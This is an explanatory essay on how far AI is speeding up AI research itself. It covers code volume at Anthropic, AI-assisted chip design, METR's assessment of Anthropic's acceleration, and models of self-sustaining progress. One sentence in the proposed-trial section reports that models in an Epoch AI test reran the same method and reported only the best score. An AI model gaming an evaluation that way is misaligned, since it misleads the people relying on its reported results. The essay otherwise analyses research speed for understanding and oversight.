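With $\beta = 0.5$ and $a = 1.5$, the left side starts at 1.75, since $w$ starts at 0.9. It drops to 1 when $w$ reaches 0.6, which happens when the second process costs 15 units and the total is 25. So progress in this example speeds up until training is four times as efficient as at the start, then slows down. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

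A growth spurt would be easy to mistake for the start of an intelligence explosion. While it lasts, progress really does accelerate without extra people or chips, and a graph of the laboratory's progress wouldn't show that the acceleration was about to end. The laboratory itself could predict the end by tracking the share of its compute used by processes that AI isn't improving.

### Eight times as much code

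A kernel's speed is easy to measure, but most infrastructure code has no comparable metric. One rough substitute is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged (added to the company's shared codebase) eight times as many lines of finished code a day as in 2024. The figure had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

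Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that even so, coding agents have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and that AI has sped up only the code. If the two kinds of work combine in a Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, eight times the code gives

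$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times the research.

If research needed code and thought in fixed proportions, extra code would be useless without extra thought, and researchers wouldn't have written eight times as much code. Even if coding took no time at all, they could only have doubled the time they spent thinking, so they would have had a use for only twice as much code.

Kwa therefore considers a range of cases between fixed proportions and free substitution. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how easily code can replace other work, with 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for Cobb–Douglas. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code implies for three values of $\sigma$, if researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

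| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also have freed a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they would have moved more of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

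The result depends much more on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In the Cobb–Douglas case, raising that share from 30% to 70% increases the speed-up from 1.9 times to 4.3 times. Kwa is quite unsure about this share.

There is also good reason to doubt that eight times the lines means eight times the useful code, because models tend to write more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If the factor is 1.83, near the middle of that range, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and the research speed-up is 2.1 times. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that figure rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters.

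Much of the new code may also be of little value. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were surely useful, but nobody at Anthropic had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. One of Kwa's colleagues suggests that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines as necessary, and half of the code left after removing the excess is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is about 2.7 times. By Kwa's formula, research would then be only 1.6 times as fast.

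Kwa's model also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, though some may write more code because directing agents is fun. Some of the code goes into Anthropic's products, which bring in revenue but don't directly speed up research.

A doubling of researchers' productivity therefore seems plausible, but the number of lines of code can't establish it. Doubling productivity would not double the pace of research, because research also needs compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

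Even if Kwa is right, the gain is mostly in throughput. A developer who responded to the argument said that agents let their team test many more product ideas, but the share of good ones stayed about the same. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as agents write it, so human review has become a bottleneck, another instance of Amdahl's law.

### Chip design as a slower route

Better chips also let a laboratory run more experiments, but they take much longer to arrive than better code. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

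| Loop | Work that AI has to take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | $10^{12}$ times |
| Chip technology | All research at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Changing the factories and printing new chips (many months) | 65% | $10^{6}$ times |
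| Chip production | All work in building and running chip factories | Building factories (years) | 80% | $10^{5}$ times |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The chances also assume full automation and leave out obstacles such as regulation.

The slower feedback loops, through chip technology and chip production, are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys, a better return than Forethought estimates for software. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. But Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because all of its work happens on computers. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on to their apprentices, which gives AI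 less to learn from. Chips also have far more room for improvement than kernels. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach and a millionfold before it came close to physical limits.

AI has been designing parts of chips for years. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to design small arithmetic circuits, and its Hopper generation of AI chips contains nearly 13,000 of them. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, and Google put the simpler version into one of its AI chips. Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing the next generation.

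The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which started using GPT-4o to help design its Jalapeño chip in early 2025. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the company's estimates. Changes proposed by AI shrank the logic of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier was 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI has since worked on a flagship AMD chip, where its models improved a combined measure of power, speed and area by up to 14% in some blocks. By OpenAI's account, this work achieved about a year's progress in under five months, and AMD has used some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

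Making one unit smaller saves a smaller percentage of the whole chip's area, just as speeding up one kernel saves a smaller percentage of the total running time. If the matrix unit took up 30% of the chip, making it 10% smaller would free 3% of the area. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the NVIDIA systems OpenAI compared it with, but most of that lead probably comes from designing the whole chip around language models rather than from the smaller circuits.

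Design is also only part of the wait for a new chip. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI had the concept in late 2024 and sent the finished design to the factory in late 2025. The company expected to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026, about two years after the concept. Getting from the initial design to the factory took nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for a chip of this kind. Even if AI had cut those nine months to zero, the project would still have taken about 15 months and so been only 1.6 times as fast. In the same two years, a laboratory that trains a new model every three months can complete the software loop eight times.

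AI may shorten the design stage further. OpenAI and Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, are building a model that can operate the design tools itself, as Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. Manufacturing time will be harder to reduce.

### When throughput pays for a better researcher

Faster code and better chips can still produce a better researcher if the laboratory uses the saved compute for a larger training run. In its announcement of Jalapeño, OpenAI (2026) describes a longer cycle, in which efficient infrastructure leads to more capable models, which bring in revenue that pays for more infrastructure.

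Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so the chip can contribute only indirectly. Suppose a laboratory uses 20% of its electricity to run agents and moves them to a chip that does 1.7 times as much work per watt. The agents then need about 12% of the laboratory's electricity, which frees about 8% for chips that train models.

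Small gains in throughput can pay for a surprisingly large training run. Take the earlier laboratory with 100 chips for its final training run and 900 for experiments, and suppose better infrastructure makes every chip 10% more productive. The 1,000 chips now do the work of 1,100. If the laboratory runs the same number of experiments as before, it can give the final run the equivalent of 200 old chips, twice as many as it had. With the elasticity of 6.5, doubling the training compute adds

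$$6.5 \times \ln 2 \approx 4.5$$

points on the ECI. By the formula for effective AI labour, that is equivalent to between 2 and 3.9 times as many copies of the old model. The larger model would probably cost about 1.4 times as much to run, which reduces the gain to between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

If running agents took 20% of the research budget and experiments took 50%, the stronger model would raise research effort by 7 to 22%, while using all the saved compute for experiments would raise it by about 5%. So the best use of faster infrastructure could be to train a stronger model to do the research, even though it directly improves only throughput.

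However, the laboratory could have doubled its training run without new infrastructure by giving up a ninth of its experiments. If that trade were as good as the formula suggests, laboratories would presumably have made it already. They may have been using too many chips for experiments, but it seems more likely that experiments are worth more than their share of the budget implies, or that 4.5 points on the ECI help research less than the formula assumes.

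## How much of the measured acceleration comes from better research labour, and how much from more compute?

By autumn 2026, AI was doing enough research that its effect might be visible in how fast models improved. METR sent a small team to Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. The second question is much harder because the same graph of benchmark scores could result from agents that are better at research, agents that work faster, more staff or more chips.

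### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after just over eleven weeks of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the team also saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

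The main public measure of the acceleration is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of test tasks is assumed to be distributed, and METR said most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

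Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, partly because of evidence that isn't public. They said that a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. The conclusion also applies only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this condition and summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

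METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

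Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, says the reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material. Full publication might not settle the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together.

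The assessment nevertheless surprised many people who follow the subject. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's own estimate had risen from "well short of" a doubling in April, in the document it published with Claude Mythos Preview, to at least 1.5 times by late September.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold, so it matters whether the figure has reached 2. Cotra describes the threshold as met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.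 METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. A threshold at exactly 2 seems impossible to apply with a measure like this, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the range from 1.1 to 2.9.

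### Other explanations for the faster progress

The acceleration could have little to do with AI doing research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread open since 2024 on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, since they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in the same way until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and got the same one-time improvement a year after OpenAI.

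This explanation fits the public data well, as well as METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgement. A one-time improvement in training methods should leave progress at its new, steady rate, whereas a growing contribution from AI researchers should increase that rate further.

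Part of the change could also be a single jump in capability. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with the arrival of Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. The multiplier rises to 1.69 if the new model's help is assumed to take ten weeks to show up in later models. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts because only the slope keeps adding to the total. The graph can't rule out either account, because it has so few models and such large error bars, though the unreleased models make it harder to argue that there was *only* a jump.

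Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Hiring increases research labour, but it isn't a result of AI research feeding back into the laboratory, and it can explain an *acceleration* only if Anthropic has been hiring faster than it used to.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra infers that if METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI is the main reason, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive.

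Better algorithms produce only part of the progress in AI, with the rest coming from larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, the algorithms have to speed up enough to make up the whole difference. Let $s$ be the share of past progress that came from training compute. For overall progress to go $g$ times as fast, algorithmic progress has to go

$$\frac{g-s}{1-s}$$

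times as fast. With $g = 2$, this is 2.5 if compute used to account for a third of progress, and 3 if it accounted for half. Cotra's own estimate is also about 2.5 to 3, which becomes 2 to 3 after allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Labour is only one input to algorithmic progress. With Cotra's exponents of one half, a 2- to 3-fold speed-up takes 4 to 9 times as much labour if compute stays fixed.

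Finally, a laboratory that progresses twice as fast also runs out of easy ideas twice as fast. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, and now grows ninefold because progress has doubled. After a year, efficiency is three times as high as it would have been at the old pace. If ideas get harder to find at a rate of $\beta = 0.5$ in the Jones equation, the same research effort then yields only $3^{-0.5}$, or 58%, of the percentage growth it would have yielded at the old pace. Maintaining the doubled pace therefore takes 1.73 times the effort, which requires three times the labour if the exponent on labour is one half. A laboratory that needed 4 times the labour at the start of the year needs 12 times by the end.

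Cotra settles on about 10 times for today (a speed-up of each researcher, not ten times the staff), while calling this very uncertain.

This calculation magnifies any error in its starting estimate of the pace of progress. If training compute used to account for half of progress, METR's lower estimate of 1.3 implies that algorithmic progress is 1.6 times as fast, which takes 2.6 times the labour. Its higher estimate of 3 implies that algorithmic progress is 5 times as fast, which takes 25 times the labour. The estimates of progress therefore differ by a little over twofold, but the labour required differs by nearly tenfold. Both labour figures would be higher if the easy ideas ran out.

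### What researchers say about their own speed

In October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated 10. But the calculation could have produced almost anything between 3 and 25, so the agreement is weak support. The 12 also came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

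People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026) points out that this was partly because the developers had little experience with AI tools, which isn't true of Anthropic's researchers. The fact that the developers overestimated the speedup is still a reason for caution.

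When a researcher says "12 times faster", the figure may be accurate only for the tasks they give to the model. If those tasks used to take 60% of the working week and now go 12 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole week's work goes only 2.2 times as fast.

In a May survey by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. One reason to expect such a gap is that people use AI for tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand. A researcher who gets an elaborate visualisation in ten minutes instead of five hours has done that task 30 times faster, but the visualisation may add almost nothing to the project.

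Formal staff surveys can have the same problems. Anthropic used one in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, citing the small number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model couldn't automate research, but for other reasons.

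By March 2026, the median answer in Anthropic's survey was that AI had multiplied staff output by 4. Greenblatt's piece for Redwood Research considers one possible meaning of this claim, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour without getting tired. Greenblatt thought this was very unlikely to be true. Nobody has experienced that alternative, so it is also hard to see how staff could make the comparison by introspection.

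Kwa's estimate from the volume of code is more modest. It puts the gain from coding agents alone at about 2.5 times in the second quarter of 2026. With no extra compute and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, this would make algorithmic progress

$$2.5^{0.55} \approx 1.7$$

times as fast. Overall progress would then be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, depending on whether training compute used to account for half or a third of it. This falls at the bottom of METR's range. The models may have improved a lot between spring and October, and they help with more than code. But there is another way to close the gap, which is that the researchers also got more chips.

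### The compute that came with the labour

Tadepalli argues that we should expect this. If AI makes researchers much more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable. A sensible laboratory will then give them more chips, and some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would come from the extra compute.

The argument uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour ($L$) and 0.45 for experimental compute ($E$). If experimental compute stays where it would have been anyway, doubling software progress takes

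$$2^{1/0.55} \approx 3.5$$

times the labour. If compute doubles along with labour, then doubling the labour is enough. The labour contributes a factor of $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$ and the compute a factor of $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$, and their product is 2.

The table applies both cases to the range of estimates for Anthropic. It assumes that training compute previously accounted for half of all progress, and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

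| Speed of overall progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour needed with no extra compute | Labour needed if compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 6.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 19 times | 5 times |

At METR's main estimate of 1.9, the gain in labour needed to explain the acceleration falls from 6.5 times to 2.8 if researchers also have nearly three times the chips. That is close to Kwa's 2.5, and it means researchers needn't have become ten times as fast.

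Dividing the credit in proportion to the exponents gives labour 55% of the joint effect and compute 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, this split reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%, with the other 36 percentage points going to compute.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the chips that train final models, not those that test ideas. Researchers may also be running more experiments, which usually takes more chips. One told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its experimental compute has grown, or whether it has grown faster than before, which an acceleration requires.

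The weakest assumption is that a laboratory can keep adding experimental compute at a constant cost. Chips are scarce, and those it moves to experiments have to come from training or from serving customers. Suppose the cost of one more chip-hour rises in proportion to $E^{\eta}$. If AI multiplies labour by $K$, and the laboratory adds compute until another chip-hour is no longer worth its cost, experimental compute grows by a factor of

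$$K^{0.55/(0.55+\eta)}.$$

With $\eta = 0$, compute grows as much as labour, as Tadepalli assumes. With a larger $\eta$, it grows less, and more of the credit goes back to AI:

| Rise in the cost of extra compute each time compute doubles | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 100% | 77% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

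AI's share of the total acceleration is below half only if the cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. That seems optimistic when every laboratory is short of chips, so AI's share is probably somewhat more than half, if METR's 80% is right. Tadepalli's broader point still holds, since compute would account for a sizeable share even if the cost rose steeply.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could reasonably credit AI with both the faster researchers and the extra chips. But if a regulator had capped experimental compute, the 36 points would have disappeared even with the same AI. Crediting AI with both is better for explaining why progress sped up, while counting compute separately is better for predicting what a limit on chips would do.

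Figures on how Anthropic divides its compute would help answer this question. METR had planned to check the division between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow. To test Tadepalli's argument, the figures would have to separate experiments from final training runs and start before October 2025.

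### Can labour replace compute?

All these calculations use a Cobb–Douglas formula, which assumes that a laboratory can always make up for missing compute with enough labour. Whitfill and Wu tested this assumption in 2025 by looking at how AI companies had responded to changing prices. If $w$ is the cost of a researcher and $r$ the cost of a unit of compute, a company that spends its money well will choose its inputs so that

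$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to researchers. The company will use twice as much compute per researcher if $\sigma$ is 0.5, four times as much if it is 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), and 16 times as much if it is 2.

Whitfill and Wu found that labour and compute looked like good substitutes when they counted all research compute alike, but like strong complements when they allowed for the growing size of the best models. The results differ because a laboratory may have ten times as many chips per researcher as before, but if a useful experiment also takes ten times as many chips, each researcher can still run only the same number of experiments. The answer therefore also depends on whether small experiments are good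 enough, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from their data.

The answer makes a big difference to Cotra's chain. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with no extra compute takes 9 times the labour under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights. It takes about 22 times the labour if labour and compute are moderate complements ($\rho = -0.4$ in the formula from the earlier discussion of compute bottlenecks). At $\rho = -1$ it is impossible, because no amount of labour can more than double the pace.

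Tadepalli's case hardly depends on the value of $\rho$. If labour and compute both triple, progress triples for any $\rho$, because the laboratory is running three copies of its old research programme. So the more labour and compute depend on each other, the harder it is to explain Anthropic's acceleration without extra experimental compute.

### A trial that would separate quality from throughput

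None of these measurements separates researcher quality from research throughput. The AECI measures the finished models, and Cotra and Tadepalli both use a single quantity for labour, which rises in the same way whether researchers choose better experiments or set up the same ones faster. Staff who say they are 12 times faster don't specify which they mean. Throughput seems to account for much of the gain, since people in the interviews talk about trying more ideas. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life". That is a reason to doubt that AI has become a much better researcher, but it doesn't measure how much AI has improved people's own choices.

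A trial could measure this directly by extending METR's pilot, which randomly assigned people to an older or a newer model. Comparing two models avoids the need for an AI-free group, which METR could no longer include because developers now so dislike working without AI. The trial would also need to randomly limit how many experiments participants could do, with some allowed up to 20 training runs and others up to 60, all the same size. All participants would have eight hours to improve the same training method.

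The results might look like this, with invented numbers for the average improvement:

| Limit | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs | 2% | 3% |
| 60 runs | 2% (time for only 20) | 6% (time for all 60) |

When both groups get 20 runs, the newer model's users gain 1.5 times as much as the older model's users, which is an improvement in quality. When the newer model's users can do up to 60 runs, they gain three times as much. The remaining factor of 2 comes from throughput and from the compute that the extra runs use.

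Even with a limit on the number of runs, someone whose model codes faster has more of the eight hours left for thinking, and may choose better experiments for that reason alone. To rule this out, the organisers could have one standard coding agent implement every participant's ideas, and stop the clock while it works. The participants and their assigned models would then only choose, design and interpret experiments.

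The organisers should also do the final scoring themselves, by repeating each winning method with new random starting weights and on a larger model. Otherwise a participant could win by rerunning the same method and reporting the best score, as the models did in Epoch AI's test. The problem has to be unpublished, or the newer model might reproduce the solution from its training data.

Such a trial would be expensive, but a large laboratory could easily afford it. If the improvement from one attempt has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, detecting the difference between average improvements of 2% and 3% with 80% probability takes about 63 attempts per model. The 20-run comparison would then need roughly 2,500 short training runs and 1,000 hours of researchers' time.

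Another group could get twice as much compute for each run. If its average improvement were 1.37 times as large, that would support Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, at least for larger experiments, and the calculations above would no longer depend on guesses. The trial would still cover only decisions that produce a benefit within eight hours. Testing whether AI helps people choose a research direction would require following randomly assigned teams for months, and by then the laboratory would probably have replaced both models.

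## Do only gains in researcher quality set AI research apart from natural science?

A trial that separates quality from throughput is worth its cost only if the two affect future progress differently. The argument that they do has five steps:

1. Progress depends on choosing, designing and interpreting experiments well, as well as on running them.
2. Faster or cheaper experiments don't improve those judgements, so judgement eventually limits the pace.
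3. In natural science, a discovery seldom improves the judgement of the people who make discoveries. AlphaFold, for instance, leaves biologists no better at deciding what to study.
4. In AI research it can, because a discovery can go into the next model, and that model does some of the research.
5. AI research therefore differs from natural science only where its results raise researcher quality. Every other gain is ordinary automation.

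The best reason to answer yes is that extra experiments add less and less progress when the same researcher keeps choosing them. Suppose a researcher tests ideas in order from best to worst. The best idea yields 1 unit of progress, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The first 100 ideas then yield 5.2 units in total and the first 1,000 yield 7.5, so ten times as many experiments produce only 1.4 times the progress. Another tenfold increase multiplies progress by only 1.3. A better researcher, whose ideas each yield twice as much, would double the progress with the original 100 experiments, and could double it again after the next improvement.

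Real ideas may not fall off so steeply, but every laboratory presumably tests what looks most promising first. So the first four steps seem roughly right. The fifth doesn't follow from them, because it also assumes that natural science has no comparable feedback and that automation can't build on itself.

### Science that improves scientists

Natural science sometimes improves its own researchers. A sharper microscope lets a biologist learn more from the same 20 experiments, which counts as a gain in quality under the fixed-experiment test. In the 1920s the statistician R. A. Fisher worked out how to randomise agricultural trials, and experimenters in many fields have drawn sounder conclusions ever since. Tools also help make better tools. Machinists use lathes to make parts for more accurate lathes, and engineers use computers to design faster computers.

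None of this set off an explosion in research capacity. Better microscopes help biologists make discoveries, but those discoveries seldom help anyone build even better microscopes. Randomisation did improve research itself, but that was a one-time gain.

Computers are a closer parallel to AI research, because each generation of chips helps engineers design the next. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research effort this progress took in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves, and find that the number of researchers has risen substantially while the achievement of each has fallen sharply. Doubling chip density at the pace of Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in every industry, product and firm they examined.

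A rough calculation from that figure shows how far the feedback fell short. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 22 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. An 18-fold rise in staff over 22 doublings is

$$18^{1/22} \approx 1.14,$$

or about 14% more researchers for each doubling. Engineers had the help of computers all along, so the 14% is what was still missing after that help.

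This gap is surprisingly small. If every doubling in density had made engineers a further 14% more productive, the same number of people could have kept Moore's law going, and with anything more than 14%, progress would have sped up. Chip companies closed the gap by hiring instead. Good ideas weren't scarce, since an 18-fold rise in staff, or about four doublings, produced 22 doublings in density. Forethought's separate estimate is similar, at five doublings in hardware per doubling of research. Better chips didn't add enough to the research workforce, because a faster computer could simulate a circuit sooner but couldn't take over the engineer's job.

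So the third step of the argument exaggerates the difference. Natural science and engineering have feedback too, including some that raises researcher quality, but it has been too weak or too rare to make up for the growing difficulty of research. AI research might be different because a model can do the researcher's work. However, enough additional engineers of the same quality could have supplied the missing 14% just as well as better engineers, if better chips had somehow produced them.

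### More researchers of the same quality

Human population growth was for a long time an example of throughput building on itself. About 200 million people were alive in the year 0, according to Forethought, and it took 1,100 years for that number to double. The doubling that began in 1760 took 140 years, the one that began in 1900 took 60, and the next took 40. More people could farm more land and invent better ways to farm, so the food supply grew faster than the population and supported still more people. Writing and schooling surely made people better at research too, but growth could speed up without anybody being born more intelligent. This feedback has since stopped, because richer families have fewer children and more output no longer leads to more people.

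Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply the same idea to AI in a deliberately simple model. In the model, an *AGI* is an AI that can do every task in AI research. Each AGI writes one paper a month and never gets better at it. The papers' only effect is to reduce the compute needed to run each AGI, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

The laboratory starts with one AGI, and the first two papers halve its running cost. That takes two months, after which the same chips run two AGIs. If the next halving takes three times as many papers, two AGIs need three months to write them, and four AGIs then need 4.5 months for the halving after that. Progress is slowing down. But if each halving takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waits are 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Each wait is three-quarters of the previous one, so even an endless series of them adds up to

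$$\frac{2}{1-0.75} = 8 \text{ months}.$$

The model therefore reaches infinite efficiency in eight months, which physical limits would prevent in reality. It still shows that better researchers aren't logically necessary for progress to speed up. More copies of the same researcher are enough, provided that each halving of cost takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

However, the model assumes that its AGIs can do the whole job from the start, including choosing what to study. Agents that write code well but choose experiments badly would produce ten times as much code for the same few people to direct, and the second step of the argument would apply in full. A laboratory may therefore need better AI researchers to start this kind of growth, even if they don't need to keep improving afterwards.

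### The 15% threshold

Whether AI research has enough feedback to speed up on its own is a question of numbers. Cunningham and colleagues make a first attempt at an answer by rearranging their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors:

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the years behind the standard estimates, efficiency roughly tripled every year, and so did the numbers of researchers and chips. The return is therefore about

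$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1.$$

The last factor, the elasticity of capability to efficiency, is again 6.5. The middle one, the elasticity of research effort to capability, therefore has to exceed $1/6.5$, or 0.15. This means progress sustains its own acceleration if a model that scores one ECI point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

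Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at no more than 9% per ECI point. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers in early 2025 was hard to distinguish from zero. Models then gained 16 ECI points, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is a factor of $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$ per point.

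The true figure could be far lower. Staff probably overestimated their gain, and it applied to their own work, which is only part of research. If that work makes up 30% of research effort, a fourfold gain comes to less than 3% per point.

But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the first eight points had brought no benefit, the last eight would have had to bring 19% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but may soon become so.

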